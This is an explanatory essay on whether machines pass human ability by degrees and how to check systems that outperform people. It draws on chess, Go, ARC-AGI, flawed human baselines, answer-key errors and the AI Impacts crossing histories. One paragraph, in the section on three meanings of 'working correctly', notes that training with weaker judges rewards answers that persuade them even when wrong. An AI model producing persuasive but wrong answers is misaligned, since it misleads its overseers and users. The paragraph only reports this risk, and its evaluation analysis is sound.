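# Whether machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence by degrees, and how to check a system that outperforms people

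## Two questions: surpassing people, and knowing that the machine is right

Computer programs now outperform the best people in a growing number of domains, including chess and Go. A *domain* is a bounded kind of task, such as playing chess, forecasting the weather or proving theorems. A program is *superhuman* in a domain when it does better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a program that wins one-minute chess games may lose when both sides have two hours.

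Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Some think machines are gradually overtaking human intelligence, one domain at a time, and others think some threshold still lies ahead. A machine that outperforms people is also hard to check, because the usual method of comparing its work with what a person would have done is no longer useful. For example, a strange move from a weak chess program is nearly always a mistake, but one from a strong program may be a good move that no person would have found.

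### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

On 3 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played the first of six games in New York against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. By move 44 Kasparov was clearly winning. Deep Blue then made a rook move that lost at once, and its team resigned. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, said in a radio piece by Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second switched to a completely different one. A bug caused the switch, and the move was in effect random.

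Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, describes the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, and an online thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes the passages. The program was going to give check with the rook, but because of the bug it played the losing move instead. The same bug, which involved how the program handled its clock, had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. An engineer fixed it that night.

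Kasparov's team knew none of this. Campbell heard that they stayed up looking for the logic behind the move. The statistician Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and that the shock damaged his play (quoted by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston). Two of the machine's builders vouch for the bug, but the evidence that Kasparov misread the move is only hearsay and inference. Kasparov, speaking to Foo through an aide, called the idea ridiculous. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who took part in the thread, came to accept that the bug was real but still dismissed the psychological story as idle speculation.

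The opposite error came the next day, in game 2. Deep Blue passed up a chance to go after pawns and played quiet, strong moves that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM's team of cheating with human help. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, checked the disputed position with the top chess programs of the day, and they all chose Deep Blue's move. For the move after it, Hyatt points to the machine's log. Deep Blue at first ranked a queen move highest, with a score of 55 on its internal scale. When the search went one step deeper, that score fell to 32 and a bishop move scored 37, so Deep Blue played the bishop move. A chess programmer would see nothing odd in the log.

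Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid, provided two clearer cases. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. It used two neural networks, a policy network that selected moves and a value network that predicted the winner. The program first learned from games between human experts, then played against versions of itself and improved by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

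Move 37 of game 2 looked wrong to the professionals. Demis Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder and head, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators at first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. According to a quotation on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. This figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was.

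In game 4, AlphaGo was ahead when Lee played move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board that commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo blundered with its reply at move 79. *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (WGBH, 2016) reported Hassabis's account that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and that the estimate "dived" only at move 87, four of AlphaGo's turns later. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned.

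Different evidence settled each case. Deep Blue's engineers found that the move the program had calculated did not match the move it played, so they could tell something had gone wrong without understanding the position. For move 37, the evidence was the rest of the game, which is weaker than it sounds because a strong player can win despite a poor move. For move 79, the evidence was the lost game, the late collapse in AlphaGo's estimate and, years later, analysis by a stronger program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review from a company that sells Go analysis, found that this program, KataGo, would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move. If that is right, Lee's brilliant move won the game only because AlphaGo answered it badly.

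Even the people who build a system are sometimes unsure whether it has made a mistake. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a set of reports published during the match, describes an early AlphaGo move in game 5 that "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game, but the win could not settle whether the move was a mistake.

### Why the two questions belong together

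Can machines surpass people by degrees, or does surpassing them require a distinct step? And how can anyone tell whether a system is working properly when it is better than the people judging it?

Chess shows how small the difference between matching people and surpassing them can be. Campbell told Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that chess had taken the field fifty years, and that even going into the last game in 1997 he expected the match to end in a draw. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. But Kasparov had resigned game 2 in a position where he could have forced a draw, according to grandmaster John Nunn's analysis from that year, reprinted in Friedel's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014). If he had found the draw and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have been tied. People could date the moment at all only because chess has a world champion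 who plays matches, while reading scans and advising on lawsuits have no world championship.

If a machine passes the best people in such a domain and no event marks it, the people checking its work will probably go on checking it in the same way. Manheim argues this with a thought experiment in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, a sensible way to test a chess program would have been to have grandmasters grade its moves. For decades the grades would have tracked the programs' strength well. By the late 1990s they would have started to go wrong, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win, and ten years later they would have been worthless. Nothing in the grading itself would have shown the change. The grandmasters would have kept grading, and would have marked the best programs down for their best moves.

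The *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. The *answer key* is the list of recorded answers that testers use for scoring. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. It compares a system's answers with the answer key, which may differ from the ground truth. In Manheim's medical example, an AI system detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The answer key, which doctors wrote, lists the patient as healthy, so the benchmark marks the system's correct answer as wrong. If the patient falls ill a year later, someone who goes back to the case can discover the error in the key.

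Treatment recommendations are harder to check. When a system recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to prescribe it. Their refusal prevents anyone from getting the evidence that could show they were mistaken. This seems to me the most worrying part of Manheim's argument, and it applies however the machine became better than people.

If machine intelligence surpassed human intelligence in a sudden leap, everyone would notice, but people would still be unable to grade the machine's individual answers. Gradual progress would also make it unclear when to stop trusting the human graders.

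Stopping too early is also a mistake. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov missed the draw in game 2 because he assumed the computer would never have allowed one. A person playing a human opponent would have tried for the draw. By deferring to the machine, Kasparov lost half a point that his own judgement might have saved.

### Three meanings of "working correctly"

People who ask whether a system is working correctly may want to know whether a particular answer is right, whether the system is reliable across the domain, or whether it is doing the task they intended and not a substitute that happens to score well. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

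The notation in Burden (2024), *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes the difference between a right answer and a reliable system exact. A task M consists of many instances, each written μ: if the task is chess, one instance is one game against one particular opponent. A system π gives a response on an instance, scored as R(π, μ). Because the response can vary from one attempt to the next, Burden defines performance on that instance as the expected score:

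ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

Whether this answer is right depends on a single R. Reliability concerns ψ over all the instances that the system will meet, weighted by how often each turns up. An average over these instances can hide how the errors are distributed. A program that reads scans with 99% accuracy might make scattered errors, or it might be perfect on common conditions and wrong every time on a rare one that makes up 1% of cases. The average is the same either way, but the difference matters greatly to a patient with the rare condition. Burden asks what to make of a chess machine that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Researchers have found weaknesses of this kind in superhuman Go programs.

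A system can give right answers and look reliable without doing the intended task. For example, a scan-reading program trained on images from two hospitals, one of which treats far sicker patients, could score well by recognising which hospital's scanner took the picture. Many of its answers would be right, and it would look reliable as long as the scans came from those two hospitals, but it would not be detecting disease. Burden discusses the corresponding fault in tests under *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

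People can also make the opposite mistake and accuse a system of failing at a task nobody set it. AlphaGo was trained to maximize its probability of winning, with no credit for winning by more. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Some of its late moves therefore looked slack to professionals, who read a shrinking lead as a sign of trouble.

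Whether a system has learned the intended task is a particular concern with *language models*, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, a stage called *pretraining*, and picks up grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, on tasks with scored answers. In Go, the rules supply the score. For a language model, the score may come from an answer key, a program that runs tests, or people who say which of two answers they prefer. When the people judging are less capable than the model, training rewards answers that persuade them, even if those answers are wrong. The judges' blind spots then affect the model itself as well as the test of it.

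### The Elo rating

Games offer one way of measuring strength that needs no judge of individual moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and turns the gap between two numbers into a prediction. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and every 400 points added to the gap between their ratings multiplies the ratio of the higher-rated player's expected score to the lower-rated player's by ten.

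For a lead of 700 points, the exponent is −700/400 = −1.75, and 10^−1.75 is about 0.018, so the expected score is 1/1.018, or about 0.98. Kasparov's rating was a record 2820 before the rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match. A program rated 3520 on the same scale would have an expected score of about 98 points in a hundred games against him. Since a draw counts as half a point, that could mean 98 wins and two losses, or 96 wins and four draws.

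The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a rating gap from a result. Deep Blue's 3½ points out of six correspond to a lead of about 58 points. AlphaGo's four wins out of five correspond to a lead of about 241, but one more win for Lee would have cut that to about 70, so a short match says little about the size of a lead.

Elo ratings still measure skill above the human level, because programs can play one another when no person is strong enough to challenge them. But they require opponents and an agreed result, which most domains lack. A rating also summarises results over many games, so it doesn't show whether a particular move is good. AlphaGo's rating would have been much the same on the day it played its brilliant move 37 against Lee Sedol as on the day it made a mistake at move 79.

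## Measuring a system against people in one domain

Before measuring whether a system beats people in a domain, an evaluator has to choose the people, the tasks, and what each side may use. These choices can determine the result.

### Choosing the people, the resources and the tasks

Chess programs are now so strong that it hardly matters which people they are compared with. A regular club player is rated about 1500, the best human player a little above 2800, and the strongest programs about 3700. A lead of 900 points means an expected score above 99%, so the programs beat everyone. The choice of people mattered a great deal in 1997, when Deep Blue would have easily beaten any club player but finished only one point ahead of Kasparov after six games.

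Radiology looks more like chess in 1997. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its developers' study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program was presumably better at this task than nearly everyone alive. It also beat the typical radiologist in the study, but not the best one. Four radiologists are too few to represent the profession. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all radiologists the program beats would run from about a fifth to nearly all.

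The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, leave even more room for choice about which people to compare a system with. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 solved 91.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, had tested 1,729 people and estimated an average of 64.2% on the same set, so o3 was well ahead of the average person. But about ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases, according to the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed*, so o3 was not ahead of a team. The organisers also tested two people on a separate private set, and they scored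 97% and 98%.

The o3 result also depended on how much money was spent. The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to reach its top score, and with six attempts it scored 82.8%. On a private set, ARC Prize put the cost at $26 a puzzle for a score of 75.7% and $4,560 a puzzle for 87.5%, while a person would do the work for about $5. A tester could have hired about 900 people for $4,560, so a fair comparison at equal cost would have been with a large team. This objection weakened about a year later, when GPT-5.2 had brought the cost down to about $12 a puzzle.

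The number of attempts affects the comparison even when money is not a concern. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. It was right on 78.7% of attempts, but it solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. Only the 78.7% is comparable with the score of a person who submits one answer per question.

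Tools can matter more than either. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, consists of small games without instructions, and the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A language model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it the state of the game, sends back its moves and determines what information it keeps between them. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6's scores by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026).

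Human players remember what they tried a minute ago, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning seems closer to the conditions under which people play. But a developer who designs a harness for one benchmark may build in help with that benchmark. A score of 62.7% or 99.9% is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which harness was used.

The last choice is the sample of tasks. Burden points out that a percentage score depends on the mix of easy and hard items, so 80% may reflect a weak system on an easy test or a strong one on a hard test. Burden would rather report a measure that doesn't change with the mix, such as the largest maze a system can reliably solve. Test questions may also overlap with the training data. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a question-answering system that scored 76%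 on a standard test but below 2% on the questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. A tester who used the whole set would have credited the system with knowledge when it was mostly repeating what it had seen.

### Measuring the human baseline

A *human baseline* is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test as the machine. Many published baselines don't meet this definition. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, the leaderboard listed a human panel at 100%. According to the LessWrong post, this meant that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle had solved at least part of it. On the 120 puzzles that decide the leaderboard scores, an average of about 4.8 people succeeded on each, which puts the average tester at 53% or lower. The testers also had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle solved,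 which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% was therefore about level with the average tester's and 47 points below the listed human score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and the best scored 91.25%, so the question is now settled, at least for the average person.

ARC Prize also says that people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but it has published the data behind the claim. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a session plus $5 for each game they beat, saw each game once, and got the same information as the AI systems. Each game was beaten by at least two people, so "100% solvable by humans" is true. But most attempts at the 25 public games failed. The listed successes add up to 145 out of 342 attempts,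 or 42%.

The benchmark described in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an AI system credit for finishing a level in few actions compared with the people who completed it. The organisers first compared systems with the second-best person, but later switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set an unbeatable standard. A score of 100% now means matching the median person who completed the level, which is a demanding standard but not a superhuman one.

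Language tests had worse problems. By 2023 the best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of tests of English understanding. Declerck and colleagues found that on seven of the ten tasks, the people used for the baseline had answered only part of the test that the systems took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they had answered 100 of the 3,245 items. The workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read carefully.

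Testers also combined the answers in different ways, taking a majority vote for some tasks and averaging individual scores for one. The choice of method can change a baseline a great deal. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and err independently, their average score is 80%, but the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 88% would therefore outperform the average but not the majority vote.

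Some of the questions had no clear answer. One SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the answer key says that "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". When Declerck and colleagues put this item to 25 people at a language technology conference, only 11 agreed with the key. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the scores gave no real evidence for or against superhuman language ability. Systems have improved enormously since 2023, but that doesn't fix the flaws in the old human baseline.

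Human baselines for benchmarks that ask questions about images were still poor in 2026. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and about 28 more gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They showed people 960 items under four conditions, varying whether the image appeared for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and whether the question came before or after it. Accuracy was 66.9% for people who glimpsed the image and then saw the question, and 81.0% for people who saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first figure and six beat the second. A glimpse is not a fair test of human vision, but most published reports don't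 give enough detail to rule out that people were tested that way.

Even the 81% is not the highest score people could reach, because participants could not zoom in. On one benchmark of small details in large pictures, they scored 60.6% at best, while the published human score was 98.95%, though the two tests also differed in items and answer format. Kang and colleagues recommend that testers show the question first, let people look as long as they want, give both sides the same answer options, and either allow zooming or say that the screen limited the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for testers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. These steps are inexpensive compared with building a benchmark.

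### Errors in the answer key

A careful baseline does not help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Suppose also that experts with the same training as the people who wrote the key make the same 50 mistakes, which are marked correct, and 20 others. They score 98%.

| Who takes the test | Agrees with the key | Is in fact right |
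|---|---|---|
| System with no errors | 950 (95%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Experts who share the key's errors | 980 (98%) | 930 (93%) |
| System that has learned the key's errors | 1,000 (100%) | 950 (95%) |

The experts appear to be three points ahead but are actually seven points behind. The perfect score in the last row is also misleading. It is a sign of imitation, because the only way to score above 95% on this test is to give some wrong answers.

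An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects, contain errors. It also says that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for AI agents at a computer's command line, revised 28 of its 89 tasks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks had copied mistakes from older ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

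ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, has a higher share of wrong labels than MMLU. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a new relabelling of its 50,000 validation images and counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong. An older relabelling gives 15.7%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the corrections depend a good deal on human judgement.

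Guo's main finding is that making a test harder can raise its share of wrong labels. Once the best systems score near the top, benchmark builders often keep only the items that systems get wrong. These include items with wrong labels, where a correct answer is marked as an error. Among the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in the study missed, 61% had a wrong label. By Guo's figures, about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survive this filter, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A test built this way would appear to show what machines can't do, but more than half of its items would be human labelling mistakes.

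Human review after the filtering seems to help. People picked out clear images by hand for ImageNet-A, and one annotator's check found that 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Errors in the answer key can also affect all models about equally and leave their ranking nearly unchanged. In one half of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by about a point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Such errors distort a comparison with people more easily, because people may make the same mistakes as those who wrote the key, while machines may not.

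In one recent case, low scores on several benchmarks suggested that the best models still struggled with advanced physics, but physicists who used the models reported otherwise. Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers review six benchmarks, each checking questions in their own subfield. On the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises, the reviewers examined 152 cases marked as model errors and attributed four to the model. In the rest, the question or reference answer was defective, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent (√6/18)P.

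On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of original questions from experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. On CritPt, a set of research-style problems, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. These gains call for some caution, partly because the corrected sets are smaller (116 questions instead of 202 on the exam). Also, on four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They would have missed any wrong answer key that happened to match the model's wrong answer, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Most of the CritPt gain came from the new grading procedure, under which the model reached 82.6% before the reviewers had repaired any questions. Still, the one-sided audit can't by itself account for a result of four real errors in 152.

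Software can search for errors in an answer key much faster than experts, but it misses many of them. *Confident learning*, a common method, trains a model on the labels and flags the items where the model confidently predicts a different label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compared this method with a review that took seven people about two years. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The software estimated an error rate between 2% and 6% and caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. Where the labellers had consistently made the same mistake, the model had learned to make it too.

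### Comparing accuracy without a true key

If every answer key contains errors, a tester might try to compare people and machines without a correct one. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to do this for tasks with a fixed list of possible labels. They look for an upper bound on the people's accuracy and a lower bound on the machine's. If the machine's lower bound is above the people's upper bound, the machine is better. By "superhuman" they mean more accurate than the average annotator, which is a much weaker claim than beating the best annotator.

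The ceiling comes from how often people agree. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of items, so they must agree at least that often. Run backwards, this says that if two equally good annotators agree on only 64% of items, neither can be more than √0.64 = 80% accurate. For K annotators, with ℓᵢ the label that annotator i gives and P the share of items on which two labels match, the ceiling on their average accuracy is

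U = √[ (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) ]

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1 and raises the ceiling when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a tighter version that counts only pairs of different people. This version is still a strict ceiling if all annotators are equally accurate, and an approximation otherwise.

The proof requires only that annotators be *positively correlated*, meaning that when one is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible, since easy items are easy for everyone. The ceiling is tightest in the limiting case, where annotators are independent.

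The floor for the machine is its agreement with the combined human label, usually a majority vote:

L = P(ℓ_machine = ℓ_combined)

This is the ordinary benchmark score. It is a lower bound on the machine's true accuracy if, on items where the combined label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. On average, the score then rejects at least as many of the machine's correct answers as it credits errors the machine shares with people.

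Since both numbers come from a finite test, the last step is to calculate how likely it is that chance produced the gap between them. For a given gap, a larger test gives more confidence.

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on two artificial tasks with known answers, naming the most common colour or shape in a picture, and both assumptions held. They then tried it on real language tasks, including SNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There, the tighter ceiling for the average annotator was 87.9%, and the model SemBERT had a floor of 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, the confidence that the model was better was above 99.9%. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, another model's floor exceeded the ceiling by a similar margin, 97.1% against 93.9%, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 62%. No model passed on a five-way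 version of the review task.

Shared errors cause problems for both the ceiling and the floor. When annotators make the same mistakes, they agree more, so the ceiling rises. It remains valid but may be too high to be useful. In the 1,000-question example, if the questions are yes-or-no and the experts' 20 extra errors fall independently, two experts agree on about 96% of the questions and the ceiling is about 98%. The faultless system's floor is only 95%, so the method fails to certify that it outperforms experts who are right 93% of the time.

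The floor can fail. If each expert instead has a 60% chance of being wrong on each of the 50 difficult questions, the majority vote of a large group will be wrong on practically all of them, but an individual expert will get about 20 right. With 20 errors elsewhere, that expert is right on 95% of the test. A model trained on majority votes might repeat all 50 errors and make five of its own, so that it is right on 94.5%. Its agreement with the key is 99.5% and the experts' ceiling works out at about 97%, so by this method the model counts as better than the experts, even though it is slightly worse.

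This is a realistic worry, because models commonly learn from labels made by the same kind of people. The problem would not show up in the agreement figures. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to test the assumptions where possible, but this brings back part of the difficulty they set out to avoid.

### Where human grading stops working

Manheim's grandmasters, who keep grading chess moves after programs have surpassed them, are in the same position as the experts in the table. Their grades work as long as the machine is usually wrong when it disagrees with human judgement. As the machine improves, it is right in a growing share of those disagreements, so its score stops rising or even falls. The problem starts near the top human level, before the machine is far ahead, because its errors there become as rare as the graders' own.

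Chess programs can still be measured once they outperform people, because they can play one another under rules that decide who has won. Manheim notes that a grandmaster who plays against a program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or far stronger, but games between programs can be used to measure the difference. Those games showed that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best human players.

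A contest between two systems depends on human judgement unless something else determines the winner, and most work has no rules that do so. Two legal programs could argue opposite sides of a case, but a human judge would have to pick the winner, so the contest would measure which program persuades the judge. If two medical programs recommended different treatments for a patient, the patient could take only one, so the results of the two treatments couldn't be compared.

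Evaluators can sometimes check a system that outperforms people by running its product and seeing whether it does its job, which Huyen calls *functional correctness* in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. A program that is supposed to find the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 should return 5, however strange its code looks. Evaluators can judge a system that schedules computing jobs to save energy by whether it lowers the energy bill. But people still write the tests and can write them badly, as the 28 revised tasks in Terminal-Bench suggest.

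Contest scores in mathematics stop being informative once people and machines both get full marks. But Manheim expected superhuman mathematics to become apparent when machines proved things that people could not, and machines have begun to do so. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Mathematicians can check such a proof even if they were unable to find it themselves.

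Accident counts measure driving safety without relying on an examiner's judgment, and Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe on that measure. But the cars obey speed limits set for human drivers, so nobody learns whether they would stay safe at much higher speeds. Later events show whether weather forecasts and many diagnoses were right. The argument is strongest for treatments that doctors refuse to try and for work such as legal advice, where neither a working product nor a later event shows decisively whether the work was good.

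The physics audit suggests another solution, which Manheim does not discuss. Although the models had outdone the people who wrote the answer keys, human reviewers could still tell who was right when they had time to revisit the problem with the model's answer in front of them. Expert judgement still worked where grading against a fixed list had failed. A tester can therefore send an expert every confident disagreement between a strong system and the key, along with a random sample of the agreements to catch errors in the system's favour. This method works as long as experts can determine for themselves which answer is right.

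## Whether the human level is passed gradually

Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner's level to beyond the best people, and many small improvements carried them there. People who think machines surpass human intelligence by degrees have histories like this in mind. Their argument has three steps:

1. In a given domain, machine performance rises over time through the *human range*, the span from a beginner to the best person.
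2. No single improvement separates a machine that is below people from one that is above them.
3. Surpassing people is therefore a process and not an event.

The first step is an empirical claim, and it would be false in any domain where a new method took programs from beginner level to better than the champion in one release.

Whether machines surpass people gradually depends on what "surpass" means. If it means having a higher rating than any person, a single improvement was enough in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. If it means beating the world champion in a match, the date is 1997. The crossing has a date under either definition, but that doesn't show that progress sped up at that point.

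Progress can therefore be gradual even if machines pass the human level on an exact date. An improvement that is large compared with the whole human range would count against gradual progress.

### Histories of four domains

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, chose a beginner's level and a top human level in each of several domains, then looked up when a machine first reached each level.

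| Domain | Reached beginner's level | Reached top or trained human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 at the latest | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | more than 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data because one rating scale covers most of its history. Programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, an average of 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. Programs thus improved at nearly the same pace above the human range as they had within it. The evidence for the 1957 rating of 800 is weak, because it comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950,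 which would lower the first average to 34 points a year. An average over half a century can also hide jumps.

For draughts, the evidence is thin at both ends of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes that its accounts contradict one another. Its evidence for beginner-level play is a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that played on television in 1956, but how well the program played is unclear. At the top of the range, the program Chinook drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew with cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having won a completed match against him.

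Early Go programs had no ratings because they rarely played in tournaments, so estimates of their strength are only informed guesses. The date when programs passed the best human players is better supported. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts from AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. A short match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 points by the Elo formula. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke unless the May version, which had just beaten him, was more than 363 points weaker than he was.

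Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet in three years instead of thirty or more, but that range was defined differently. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases the beginner's level on five people, the researchers and some friends, whose median error rate was 19% with five guesses for each picture. The upper level is the score of one annotator who had practised the categories and was wrong on 5.1% of 1,500 images. A program from 2015 was wrong on 4.5%, but the sampling error on the annotator's score is about half a percentage point either way, so the program may not have been ahead.

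The range of human skill at a task depends partly on how hard people have worked to get better at it. Millions of people play chess, and the best have studied it since childhood, so the gap between beginner and champion is very large. Nobody makes a career of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. This could explain much of why machines took forty-nine years to cross the human range in chess and only three in image classification.

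The collection is also small and consists mostly of games. Its index, AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, adds only StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease. Machines took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game, according to AI Impacts (2020). Similar histories are hard to write for most work, because testers often compare machines only with experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, and nobody records when the machines passed beginners or average people.

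Years are also a poor measure of how gradual the change was. Computers became vastly faster between 1957 and 2006, and a field with more money and faster machines might have made the same progress in a fraction of the time. The histories show that programs spent a long time inside the human range in three old games, but not how long they will spend there in the next domain.

### The argument that the human range is narrow

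The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a general system would cross the human range very quickly. An ordinary person and Einstein have almost the same brain, with about the same number of neurons and the same evolutionary history, while a mouse and a chimpanzee differ enormously. A scale of intelligence that reflected these facts would place all of humanity in a short stretch near the top, whereas people tend to imagine a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein as roughly equally spaced. A system that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass from ordinary person to Einstein in days.

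The blogger Scott Alexander found the argument for a narrow human range convincing until he looked at the histories that Katja Grace had collected for AI Impacts. Chess programs took half a century to cross the human range, and they should have crossed it faster if it were narrow. Alexander considered several explanations for this.

Grace's own explanation for the wide range of human ability was that people carry different loads of harmful mutations, which leave some of them far below what a human brain can do at its best. Alexander thought this could explain why people differ from one another, but not why those differences look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

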